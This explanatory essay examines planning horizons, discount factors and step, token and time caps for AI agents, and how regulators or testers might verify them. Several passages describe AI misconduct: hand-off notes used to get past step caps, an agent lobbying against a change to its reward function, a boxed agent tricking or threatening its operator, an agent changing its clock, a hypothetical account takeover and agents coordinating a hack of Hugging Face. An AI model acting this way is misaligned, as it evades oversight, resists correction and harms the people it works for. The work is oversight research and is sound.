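In one test, the planner turned a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games into 16 features spread over ten rounds of work. Before each round, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what the finished work should do, listing 27 requirements for the third round alone. The three agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but their game responded to the player's input and the single agent's didn't.

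The planner's file strongly affected how much the agents attempted. Anthropic had told the planner to be ambitious, and without the planner, the generator started coding straight away and produced a program with fewer features. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic kept the planner but stopped dividing the work into rounds, because the newer model could stay on track by itself.

Hand-off files like these can make a step cap ineffective. Suppose a harness stops an agent working on the Build project after five steps. The first session completes five of the nine building steps and leaves a note that four remain. The second session completes those four and earns the first payment of 5 on its last step. Neither session exceeds the cap. This requires the second agent to follow the note, but a harness of this kind instructs it to read the hand-off file and continue.

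Agents already complete large projects over many sessions. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The project cost $20,000, or about $10 per session, so a limit on the cost of each session would have been a poor guide to the size of the project.

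### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In a much larger project, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. The project ran from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify, and the agents produced about six billion tokens while writing it.

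The agents' first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that they made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory of some of Prove2Me's developers, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones that would together prove it, and other agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. The final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, but each agent only had to work on one small part at a time. The graph of statements held the long plan and supplied subgoals, much as a high-level robot planner does for a low-level planner with a short window. A researcher also gave occasional instructions about which parts to do first.

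*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One lead agent and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time was left.

| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
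| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Duration | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The comparison favours the second run, because its agents used a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof. It still shows that a time limit is a poor guide to the size of a project, since a two-day limit would have stopped the first team but not the second.

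Limits on single agents would have been just as uninformative. The second team's agents wrote an average of about 2 million tokens each. At the published price of Claude Fable 5.2, that costs $80 per agent and $80,000 for the team, excluding the cost of the tokens they read.

### METR's time horizon

METR defines an agent's 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The term is easy to confuse with a planning horizon. METR pays experts to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each agent attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

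METR warns that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work by itself. An agent with a twelve-hour time horizon may need much less time than that to complete a task that takes a person twelve hours.

The measure doesn't show how far ahead an agent looks either. METR's typical long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent could complete it by fixing each problem as it appears, without predicting the next. A chess player, by contrast, may look many plies ahead to choose a move in under a minute.

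Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Cotra (2026) estimates a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of the tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Developers have released stronger models since then.

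Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for the fact that METR's human times are estimates. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

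Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

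METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work whose success takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

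## Setting and checking a depth limit compared with a discount factor

A developer can easily set a depth limit of H = 5 or a discount factor of γ = 0.8 in a settings file, but a customer or regulator may want to know whether the agent keeps to it. Whether they can find out depends on whether the developer can state the limit exactly, whether anything enforces it while the agent runs, whether an inspector can check it from the code, logs or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), and whether an observer can infer it from the agent's behaviour.

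| System | Exact statement | Enforcement while running | Check from code, weights or logs | Inference from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with leaf values of zero | Yes, H steps | Yes, by a counter | Yes, from the search code | Tests can refute the limit but not prove it |
| Planner with learned leaf values | Yes for the search, no for the leaf values | Search depth only | Code shows H, and training records show how the leaf values arose | Search and leaf values are hard to tell apart |
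| Network trained with γ | Yes, as a training setting | No | Training records show γ, but the weights don't | Only with assumptions about rewards |
| Language-model agent with caps | Yes, in steps, tokens, time or money | Yes, mostly between model calls | Yes, if the code really applies the caps | Shows how long it runs, not how far ahead it looks |

### A counter in the code

A depth limit is easiest to check when the planner uses leaf values of zero. The search code starts a counter at H, lowers it by one for each simulated step, and adds nothing to the score once the counter reaches zero. An inspector can read this code to confirm that a plan's score depends only on the first H rewards. The inspector also has to check that the counter falls once per elapsed step rather than once per macro-action, and that no search extension raises it.

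A planner with learned leaf values can have the same counter, but an inspector also has to find out which discount factor the developer used to train those values.

A planner can also multiply rewards by γ in its own search code, where γ is as easy to read as H. A developer can also use a cutoff only in training, as MONA does, which leaves no counter in the finished network. Much of the practical difference between the two limits therefore arises because developers normally put a planning horizon in the program that runs but often use a discount factor only in training.

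### A known depth with unpredictable results

Even an inspector who has confirmed a planner's depth may be unable to predict what it will do over many steps. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every model predictive controller with a horizon of one, whether the system will settle at its target from every starting state.

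The proof uses simple controllers. In a one-variable version, the next state is 2ax + u, where x is the current state, u is the action and a is a fixed number. The controller minimises u² plus the square of the next state, and must keep the next state between −1 and 1. The best action makes the next state equal to ax, or to the nearest limit if ax is outside that range. This system settles at zero whenever a is strictly between −1 and 1.

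The same kind of controller, with many variables that all affect one another, can reproduce any system that multiplies its state by a matrix and then clips each number to between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system settles. Löfberg also shows that three state variables and six inputs are enough if the limits on them can be as complicated as needed.

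The theorem rules out a method that works for every controller. Engineers can still prove that a particular controller is stable, for instance by giving it a suitable terminal cost and terminal set.

### How long the planner takes to decide

Engineers can also certify how long a controller will need for each decision. This matters because a controller that is still calculating when the next action is due has effectively failed.

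Many controllers use an *active-set* solver. It starts with a guess about which limits the best plan will reach, solves the resulting equations, and revises the guess until it finds the best plan. In the worst case, the number of revisions grows exponentially with the number of planned actions, but it is usually much smaller.

*A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (2020) describes how to calculate, before the controller runs, the maximum number of rounds the solver can take. The method divides the possible states into regions, and the solver goes through the same sequence of guesses for every state in a region. The longest sequence gives the maximum number of rounds. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses these sequences to calculate the longest possible running time.

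Such certificates can fail if they assume exact arithmetic. Arnstrom and Axehill (2022), in *Lift, Partition, and Project*, warn that rounding errors can make the solver take more rounds than certified and, in the worst case, cycle forever despite a finite certified limit. They extend the method to account for these errors.

Certifying a running time does not certify a horizon, because a fast computer might solve a 50-step problem in the time a slow one needs for five steps. The running time also gives no information about what the leaf values contain.

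### Planners without a counter

For many controllers, engineers can solve the planning problem in advance for every possible state and store the answers, a method called *explicit model predictive control*. When the model and limits are linear and the costs are quadratic, the best action is a *piecewise affine* function of the state. This means the possible states divide into regions, and a linear formula gives the action in each one.

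Take the earlier example of a deviation x that doubles at every step unless the controller acts. With H = 2, the best action was u = −x. If the action also has to stay between −1 and 1, the complete solution is:

| Deviation | Action |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | 1 |
| From −1 to 1 | −x |
| Above 1 | −1 |

A controller that looks up its action in this table behaves the same as the planner, but it has no search or counter. H also can't be worked out from the table. A planner with H = 1 and a terminal cost of x² produces the same three rows, because its terminal cost takes the place of the second step's cost.

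Engineers use such tables because looking up an action takes little computation. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) describes storing one on a low-cost chip that controls an electric motor. But the number of regions can grow quickly, so *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) presents explicit control as practical only for small problems with short horizons. In the method that *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) describes for controlling a satellite's orientation, the program may have to search all the regions to find the one containing the present state.

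A neural network can store the same rule. In the example, a single neuron can do this by multiplying x by −1 and clipping the result to the range from −1 to 1. *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (2024) shows how larger networks of such clipping neurons can represent linear control laws exactly, and *YANNs* (2025) does this with a different network design.

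An exact copy of a depth-limited planner's choices, stored as a table or a network, is as short-sighted as the planner. An inspector who receives only the copy can't confirm this, so the depth limit becomes as hard to check as a discount factor used in training. An inspector who also has the original planning problem could solve it again and compare the answers.

### What a trained network keeps of γ

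The training software applies γ, but the finished network takes in a state and produces an action, and it doesn't have to multiply anything by γ to do so. Training logs can record the value the developer used, but they don't measure how the network's actions balance immediate and later rewards.

Many values of γ can lead to the same policy. In the Work and Build example, Build is the better choice for every γ above about 0.836. An agent trained successfully with γ = 0.85 would therefore behave the same as one trained successfully with γ = 0.999, although their effective horizons are about 7 and 1,000 steps.

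A network's behavior may also match no discount factor. Suppose a developer trains it with γ = 0.8 in a world where Build always pays 5 per step, so the network learns to work. If the payoff then rises to 500, an agent that discounted at 0.8 would build, but the network may keep working because it never had to compare payoffs in training.

The opposite error is more worrying for safety. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with γ = 0 that still learned to give up immediate reward to benefit their future selves. A network can also learn to look ahead internally, whatever γ its developer used.

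### Why choices don't reveal a discount factor

An observer who wants to recover γ from an agent's choices also has to know something about the rewards, as economists found when they tried this with people. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) summarises the two classic results. Rust showed in 1994 that an observer can't infer the discount factor from choices without further restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that, if preferences are unrestricted, choice probabilities alone aren't enough to separate the discount factor from current payoffs.

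Suppose an agent starts building the factory whenever it can. It might have γ = 0.9 and build for the later payoff, or it might have γ = 0 and receive a reward of 2 for each building step, more than the 1 it would get from working. In both cases, the agent takes the same nine steps and then runs the factory.

The problem remains if the agent chooses at random and the observer knows every probability exactly. The standard model assumes that an agent is more likely to choose actions with a higher value:

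V(s) = ln Σ exp(r + γ·V(s′))

probability of an action = exp(r + γ·V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the reward for an action, s′ is the state it leads to, and the sum covers all available actions. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the logarithm of the agent's probability of choosing each action is a reward that always fits perfectly.

If an agent builds 80% of the time and works 20% of the time, this reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for building and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for working. If V is zero in every state, the first equation holds because 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and ln 1 = 0, and the second gives the observed 80% and 20%. γ multiplies zero in both equations, so it can have any value. The observations therefore fit a completely short-sighted agent and a very far-sighted one equally well, even if both have the same rewards.

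Telling the observer γ doesn't reveal the rewards either. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state and replace the reward r with

r + Φ(s) − γ·Φ(s′),

using the average of Φ(s′) if the next state is random. When the agent adds up discounted rewards along a path, the Φ of each later state appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out. Every plan from the same starting state therefore gains the same amount, and the agent's choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this as a theorem and adds that no amount of data removes the ambiguity. An even simpler case appears in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016): if every action earns the same reward, every behaviour is optimal.

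### Extra information that helps

Observers can learn more about how an agent weighs the future if they know how some of its rewards relate to one another. Suppose an observer knows that building costs the agent the same today at two sites, but that one site will be more profitable later. If the agent builds more often at the more profitable site, the difference must come from the weight it gives to the future.

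Magnac and Thesmar proposed a restriction of this general kind. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) consider its practical value limited because it compares sequences of choices that rarely correspond to anything economists study. They restrict immediate payoffs instead, as in the example of the two sites.

Observing several agents or environments can also help an observer infer rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In many applications, an observer can work out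 both the reward and the discount factors from these experts' behaviour.

People who test AI systems have an advantage over economists because they can put copies of the same agent into environments they designed. For example, they could tell the agent that someone will demolish the factory as soon as it is finished. An agent that builds for the later income should stop, while one rewarded for each building step should continue.

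But they can't assume that the agent cares about the reward it was trained on, because the network may have learned to pursue something else. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

### Testing for a cutoff

A tester can use similar tests to look for a cutoff. If the rewards are known, the tester can keep raising Build's payoff. A discounting agent will eventually choose Build, but a planner with a cutoff of nine steps or fewer never will.

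If the agent switches from refusing to accepting even once, it doesn't have the supposed limit, but repeated refusals don't prove that it does. An agent that still refuses at 1,000 per step may have a cutoff of nine steps or fewer, or a γ below about 0.46. The tester has to read the code to find out which.

### Hard and soft limits on agents

With language-model agents, the harness can count steps and spending. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, distinguish soft limits from hard ones. Under a *soft* limit, the model sees how much of its budget remains and is relied on to stay within it, which models often fail to do when the budget is tight. Under a *hard* limit, a separate program checks the total after each action and stops the run once it reaches the limit, whatever the model does.

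Even a hard limit can take effect late, because the monitor receives a model call's token count only when the call ends. If an agent has 1,000 tokens left and its next call uses 20,000, the monitor can stop only the call after that. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. A developer can reduce the overrun by also limiting the output of each call.

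For teams, Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its helpers never add up to more than its own. An agent with 20 steps left that starts 20 helpers can give each only one step.

The paper reports no violations of this rule in 50 runs with three agents. The software checked the rule only when it assigned budgets, so this result is consistent with one agent exceeding its budget by 16,000 tokens. A strict limit on a team therefore needs some reserve for overruns.

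In another experiment, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Ye and Tan compared runs with and without a contract on 70 programming problems:

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The difference in problems solved could be due to chance. The agents with a contract also received messages about their remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of hard and soft limits. On average, they used far fewer than 50,000 tokens, which suggests that the lower number of rounds and the messages mattered more than the token limit.

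### A number that nothing enforces

A limit can appear in a settings file and still have little or no effect. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in *Bounded Loops* that this happened in their own harness, where an agent repeats a task until a separate checking program accepts the result or the budget runs out.

All 69 task files included a time limit. The software validated the limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards. But it compared the limit with the elapsed time only before each attempt, so an attempt that had started could continue past it. In one task with a 120-second limit, a single attempt ran for more than 300 seconds and stopped only because another part of the software had its own default limit of 300 seconds.

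The lack of enforcement had also hidden a second mistake. In 65 of the 69 files, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each, but when the team measured real agents, the median attempt took 48.3 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a simple demonstration program that finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds.

Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the software so that it also stops an attempt in progress. To confirm that their new test would catch the old fault, they removed the enforcement and ran a task with a two-second limit. The task ran for 60.1 seconds. They recommend asking, for every limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

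The same advice applies to a planning horizon. A developer could give a planner with H = 5 the choice between Work and Build and check that it chooses Work. If someone later removed the counter, so that the search continued to step 12 or beyond, the planner would choose Build and the test would fail.

Their harness does allow an operator to calculate the maximum number of attempts before a run. If a later task fails, the system can send work back to an earlier one and restore the attempts of every task it repeats. The total is at most

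(R + 1) × the sum of the attempts allowed for each task,

where R is the number of times the whole project may send work back. With three tasks of five attempts each and R = 2, the limit is 45. R has to apply to the whole project. If each task had its own allowance, two tasks could keep restarting each other while both counters showed attempts remaining.

Logs need to be checked as carefully as limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that outsiders could detect tampering with their log, because each entry contains a code calculated from the one before. But for four releases the software didn't write those codes, so the proof, though correct, didn't apply to the log the software actually produced.

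### What a time budget makes checkable

A working time limit makes some safety questions easier to answer. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that must decide whether a program written by an AI assistant will ever perform a forbidden operation.

If programs can run without a time limit, no method can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Consider a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it requires proving the conjecture, and running it for a million steps without a violation isn't enough.

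With a limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in a sealed-off test environment for T steps and see what happens. But no faster method can be right about every program. The proof constructs a program that does the following:

1. It runs the gatekeeper's checking method on its own code.
2. If the answer is "safe", it performs the forbidden operation.
3. If the answer is "unsafe", it does nothing.

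If the checking method answers well before step T, the program has enough steps left to make that answer wrong. A method that is always right must therefore use roughly the whole budget on this program. A faster method must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

The theorem is a worst-case result for an agent that is allowed to write and run any code. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with random programs, short tests usually gave the right answer. Some programs are also still easy to check, such as a planner with a visible counter and leaf values of zero.

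The time limit also changes the question from whether a program ever performs the forbidden operation to whether it does so within T steps. A program that performs it at step T + 1 counts as safe, so the answer is useful only if something stops the program at step T. Finite memory also limits a program, but much less tightly. A program with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states and could pass through an enormous number of them before doing harm.

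### A ban on capable long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The definition covers algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another because it seems better for a given goal over a long time horizon. The paper also proposes mandatory reporting.

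They favour a ban on building such agents because they don't expect tests to show which ones are safe. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that a test can't safely give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control, because the agent might succeed. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well until its developers release it. Cohen would relax the ban if researchers found a way to verify that such agents were safe.

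The definition concerns what an agent prefers, not how deep it searches, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by setting H = 5 and adding far-sighted leaf values. The definition doesn't specify how long a "long" horizon is. A regulator would also need training records to apply it, because an agent's weights and behaviour don't reliably show how much it values the future. The word "designed" could also exclude agents that learned to pursue long-term goals by accident.

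A regulator would also have to decide which agents are capable enough to fall under the ban. Cohen and colleagues would count a system as dangerously capable if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) says the only specific measure Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computation used in training, and argues that this misses agents that owe much of their ability to search and reasoning after training.

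### A limit on autonomous actions

Osogami proposes to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself. If experience then shows that all sequences of up to 1,000 actions carry very little risk, the regulator could allow 1,001. An agent that hasn't finished within the limit would have to consult a person and continue under supervision.

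Each developer would send the regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit with an explanation of how to count steps, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An inspector could check the limit from logs without knowing the agent's goals, discount factor or search depth. But like other step caps, the limit doesn't stop the agent from pursuing a distant outcome.

Extrapolating from 1,000 actions to 1,001 depends on the assumption that one more action changes the risk only slightly. Build is a simple counterexample, because the first nine steps of building bring no reward and nothing about the tenth can be inferred from them. Nobody can test every sequence either, because even with only ten possible actions there are 10^1000 sequences of length 1,000.

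The limit also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as using an online service or interacting with a person, and not internal steps such as writing a token of reasoning. This avoids a problem with limits on computation, which is that an agent can learn to do in one internal step what used to take many. But one outside action can start a long-running program, so the regulator would also need a rule for counting what that program does.

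Osogami suggests that the agent could enforce the limit by tracking its own actions and stopping when it reaches the limit, perhaps because its objective rewards stopping. Ye and Tan would call this a soft limit. A counter in the harness would be safer because it doesn't rely on the agent to stop itself.

When several agents work together, Osogami would count all their actions as one connected graph. If three agents take 400 actions each on a shared project, the total is 1,200, which exceeds 1,000 even though no single agent does. A central controller can keep this count. Without one, the agents would have to report their actions to each other.

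Agents can also cooperate by chance. One company's agent might publish a piece of code, and another company's agent might find it and build on it, without either company knowing. Osogami says there is currently no solution for this case.

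## Which dangers a short planning horizon removes

Suppose a planner stops after H steps, gives every leaf a value of zero, and passes every test of its counter. How much safer is it? Holtman expects three benefits from an agent of this kind, which plans a fixed number of steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely:

- The agent never starts a plan that pays off only after its horizon, so overseers have fewer possible outcomes to foresee.
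- Its reward function can be wrong about the far future without causing immediate danger.
- People could exploit its short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

### Investments that pay off too late

An earlier paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), has a good test case for the first benefit. It simulates an agent that runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At every step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying. After the sixth step, people plan to change its reward function so that it loses 2 points for each petrol car. Each lobbying action delays this change by L steps. In the simulations, a far-sighted agent lobbied against the change, and when L was large enough, the change never happened.

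Lobbying costs 2 points, and each step of delay is worth 10, because the agent earns 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. A planner with a plain cutoff would therefore behave as follows:

| Planning horizon H | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never lobbies | Never lobbies |
| 2 | Never lobbies | Prevents the change for ever |
| 3 | Delays the change by one step | Prevents the change for ever |

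With L = 1 and H = 2, the agent at the sixth step expects 18 + 20 = 38 points if it lobbies and 20 + 10 = 30 if it doesn't. It lobbies and faces the same choice at the next step, so it can keep its old reward function forever without planning more than two steps ahead. With L = 0.5, a delay takes two lobbying actions, so the benefit arrives on the third step and the planner with H = 2 ignores it.

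Holtman's claim is correct as stated, but a short planning horizon protects people only from plans that take a long time to benefit the agent. The 2020 paper has a remedy that works however quickly the agent would benefit. The remedy is to compensate the agent for whatever it would lose from the change, and in the simulations this stopped the lobbying at every value of L.

Because an agent can also start a longer scheme by accident, Farquhar and colleagues say they can't easily prove that short-sighted training rules out any class of reward hacks.

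### Errors about the far future

With a moving horizon of H steps, a mistake in the reward function starts to affect the agent's plans H steps before the event that the mistake concerns. If an agent plans one day ahead, its developers have until the day before the event to correct the mistake. This is an advantage over a far-sighted agent, which might act on the same mistake years earlier.

But a short horizon also makes the reward function harder to write, because it has to account for lasting damage at the moment the agent causes it. Suppose an agent manages a forest where careful harvesting earns 1 per step forever, and felling every tree earns 8 at once and nothing afterwards. A planner with a cutoff of seven steps or fewer fells the forest, even if its reward function assigns timber exactly the right value. The designer could add a penalty for felled trees, but choosing its size requires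 a judgement about the far future. Like the car that couldn't stop before the wall, the agent also ignores hazards just beyond its horizon.

### A weakness that opponents can exploit

In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) calculated how much a player with full foresight can win from one that looks only one or two steps ahead. The short-sighted player assigns a value to each position at its search limit, and its opponent knows those values.

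Both search depth and leaf values affect how exploitable a player is. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, a player with a lookahead of 1 lost more than necessary even when its leaf values were exactly right for best play by both sides. With a lookahead of 2, it did as well as a perfect player. Adding random errors to the leaf values let the opponent win more at both depths. In a slightly larger game, a lookahead of 1 was much worse than 2 when the errors were small, but about the same when they were large.

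To exploit this weakness, people would need to know the agent's leaf values and calculate a winning strategy. If they were wrong about the values, the agent might exploit them instead. Kroer and Sandholm show that calculating the strategy can be easy if the agent looks one step ahead and can see the full state of the game, but in most other cases the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. Their program usually solved the two small games within seconds, but did not solve a poker game with 1,935 positions within two hours.

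Developers also have good reasons to remove the weakness. Brown and colleagues made a depth-limited poker program much harder to exploit by giving each leaf of its search tree several scores. Deep Blue also had a limited search depth, but it beat the world chess champion.

People with bad intentions can also exploit this weakness. A fraudster could offer the planner a small gain now in exchange for a large loss beyond its horizon, and the planner would accept.

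### Ending the episode when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes Boxed Myopic AI, an agent that plans only to the end of its current episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. An episode lasts a set number of steps, but if the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens and all its remaining steps earn zero reward.

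The boxed agent considers only rewards from the current episode, so it has a fixed lifetime rather than a moving horizon. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over. By then its rewards are settled, so it gains nothing from an outside scheme, however quickly the scheme works. Holtman's short-horizon agent could still benefit from a fast one.

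The argument depends on several assumptions:

- No information can leave the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The agent's set of possible world models includes a correct one.
- Among sufficiently accurate models, those in which the agent's actions affect its current rewards through the outside world need more memory than the correct one.

The last assumption deals with a loophole explained in the full version of the paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number. If nobody has ever altered the computer's memory, the agent's past experience fits this belief as well as it fits the correct one.

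The designers therefore make the agent favour world models that use little memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. Their evidence for the memory assumption is modest. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with environment size.

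The proof doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that this argument is informal, both in the original paper and in the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run in practice.

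Even a boxed agent might give convincing but wrong answers, or threaten the operator with harm outside the room to get a higher reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can correct wrong answers by trial and error, and that an operator could defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving. Neither reply covers harmful advice that the operator follows in good faith. The agent has no reason to cause or prevent harm outside the room.

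### Harm within the horizon

Outside a sealed room, a capable agent may be able to do great harm before its horizon ends. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thinks an extremely capable system could do a lot of damage within hours, and he considers even a horizon of seconds risky. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The incident is evidence of how much agents can do in a few days, but those agents had no known planning limit, so it isn't evidence of how agents with short horizons behave.

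*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that theories of power-seeking are more likely to predict agents' behavior if the agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. The cutoff doesn't remove the incentive to gain such power if an agent can do so in fewer than H steps.

Holtman describes a separate safeguard that stops an agent when the total reward it expects rises above a set maximum. A quick scheme with an unusually large reward could trigger this safeguard if the planner predicts the reward correctly. Holtman argues that no single mechanism can remove all the risk and recommends several independent ones.

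A limit measured in hours also depends on a clock, which the agent may be able to change. In an online discussion, one participant proposed an agent that earns money for a day and then shuts itself down. Such an agent could gain by changing the clock to extend the day. The participant suggested launching a space probe years in advance to broadcast the time with a cryptographic signature, so that the agent couldn't easily fake the time.

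### When a shorter horizon makes things worse

Demski points out that shortening the horizon doesn't make every agent steadily safer. If an agent's goals match what people want, a long horizon is best. As the horizon gets shorter, the agent becomes more willing to destroy resources for quick gains. Eventually the horizon is so short that the agent can't do much damage and is fairly easy to control. How short it must be depends on the agent's abilities, and nobody knows how to determine that in advance.

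Suppose the agent in the forest example can also take over its owner's accounts, which slightly reduces its reward at first but brings a large reward on the fifth step.

| Planning horizon H | Fells the forest? | Has a reason to take over the accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

A developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 6 would lose the forest and gain no protection against the takeover. If a more capable agent could complete the takeover in two steps, even a horizon of 3 steps would be too long.

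This is one reason some researchers prefer fully myopic systems, which consider only the current request. But people then have to judge which actions are useful in the long run, as they do in MONA.

### Whether short-horizon systems are enough

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people could get most of the benefits of AI from systems with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if it is to produce something people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently judge the strategy until the company has tried it.

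They compare two firms, one run by a person who has AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second firm would have a large advantage, because the world is harder to predict further into the future. A sophisticated weather model is far better than a simple one for the next few days, but has little advantage for a day several months away. They expect the same of business and politics.

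They also think long-term goals are harder to train. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent reaches a reward 50 steps away only about 0.5% of the time. Training on short tasks avoids this problem.

Critics dispute the comparison with weather. One commenter pointed out that wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time, so an early advantage doesn't have to be lost to random events. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army test scores, in which future chief executives and politicians did worse than people in professions such as medicine. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers this weak evidence, because running a company also requires experience and abilities that such tests don't measure.

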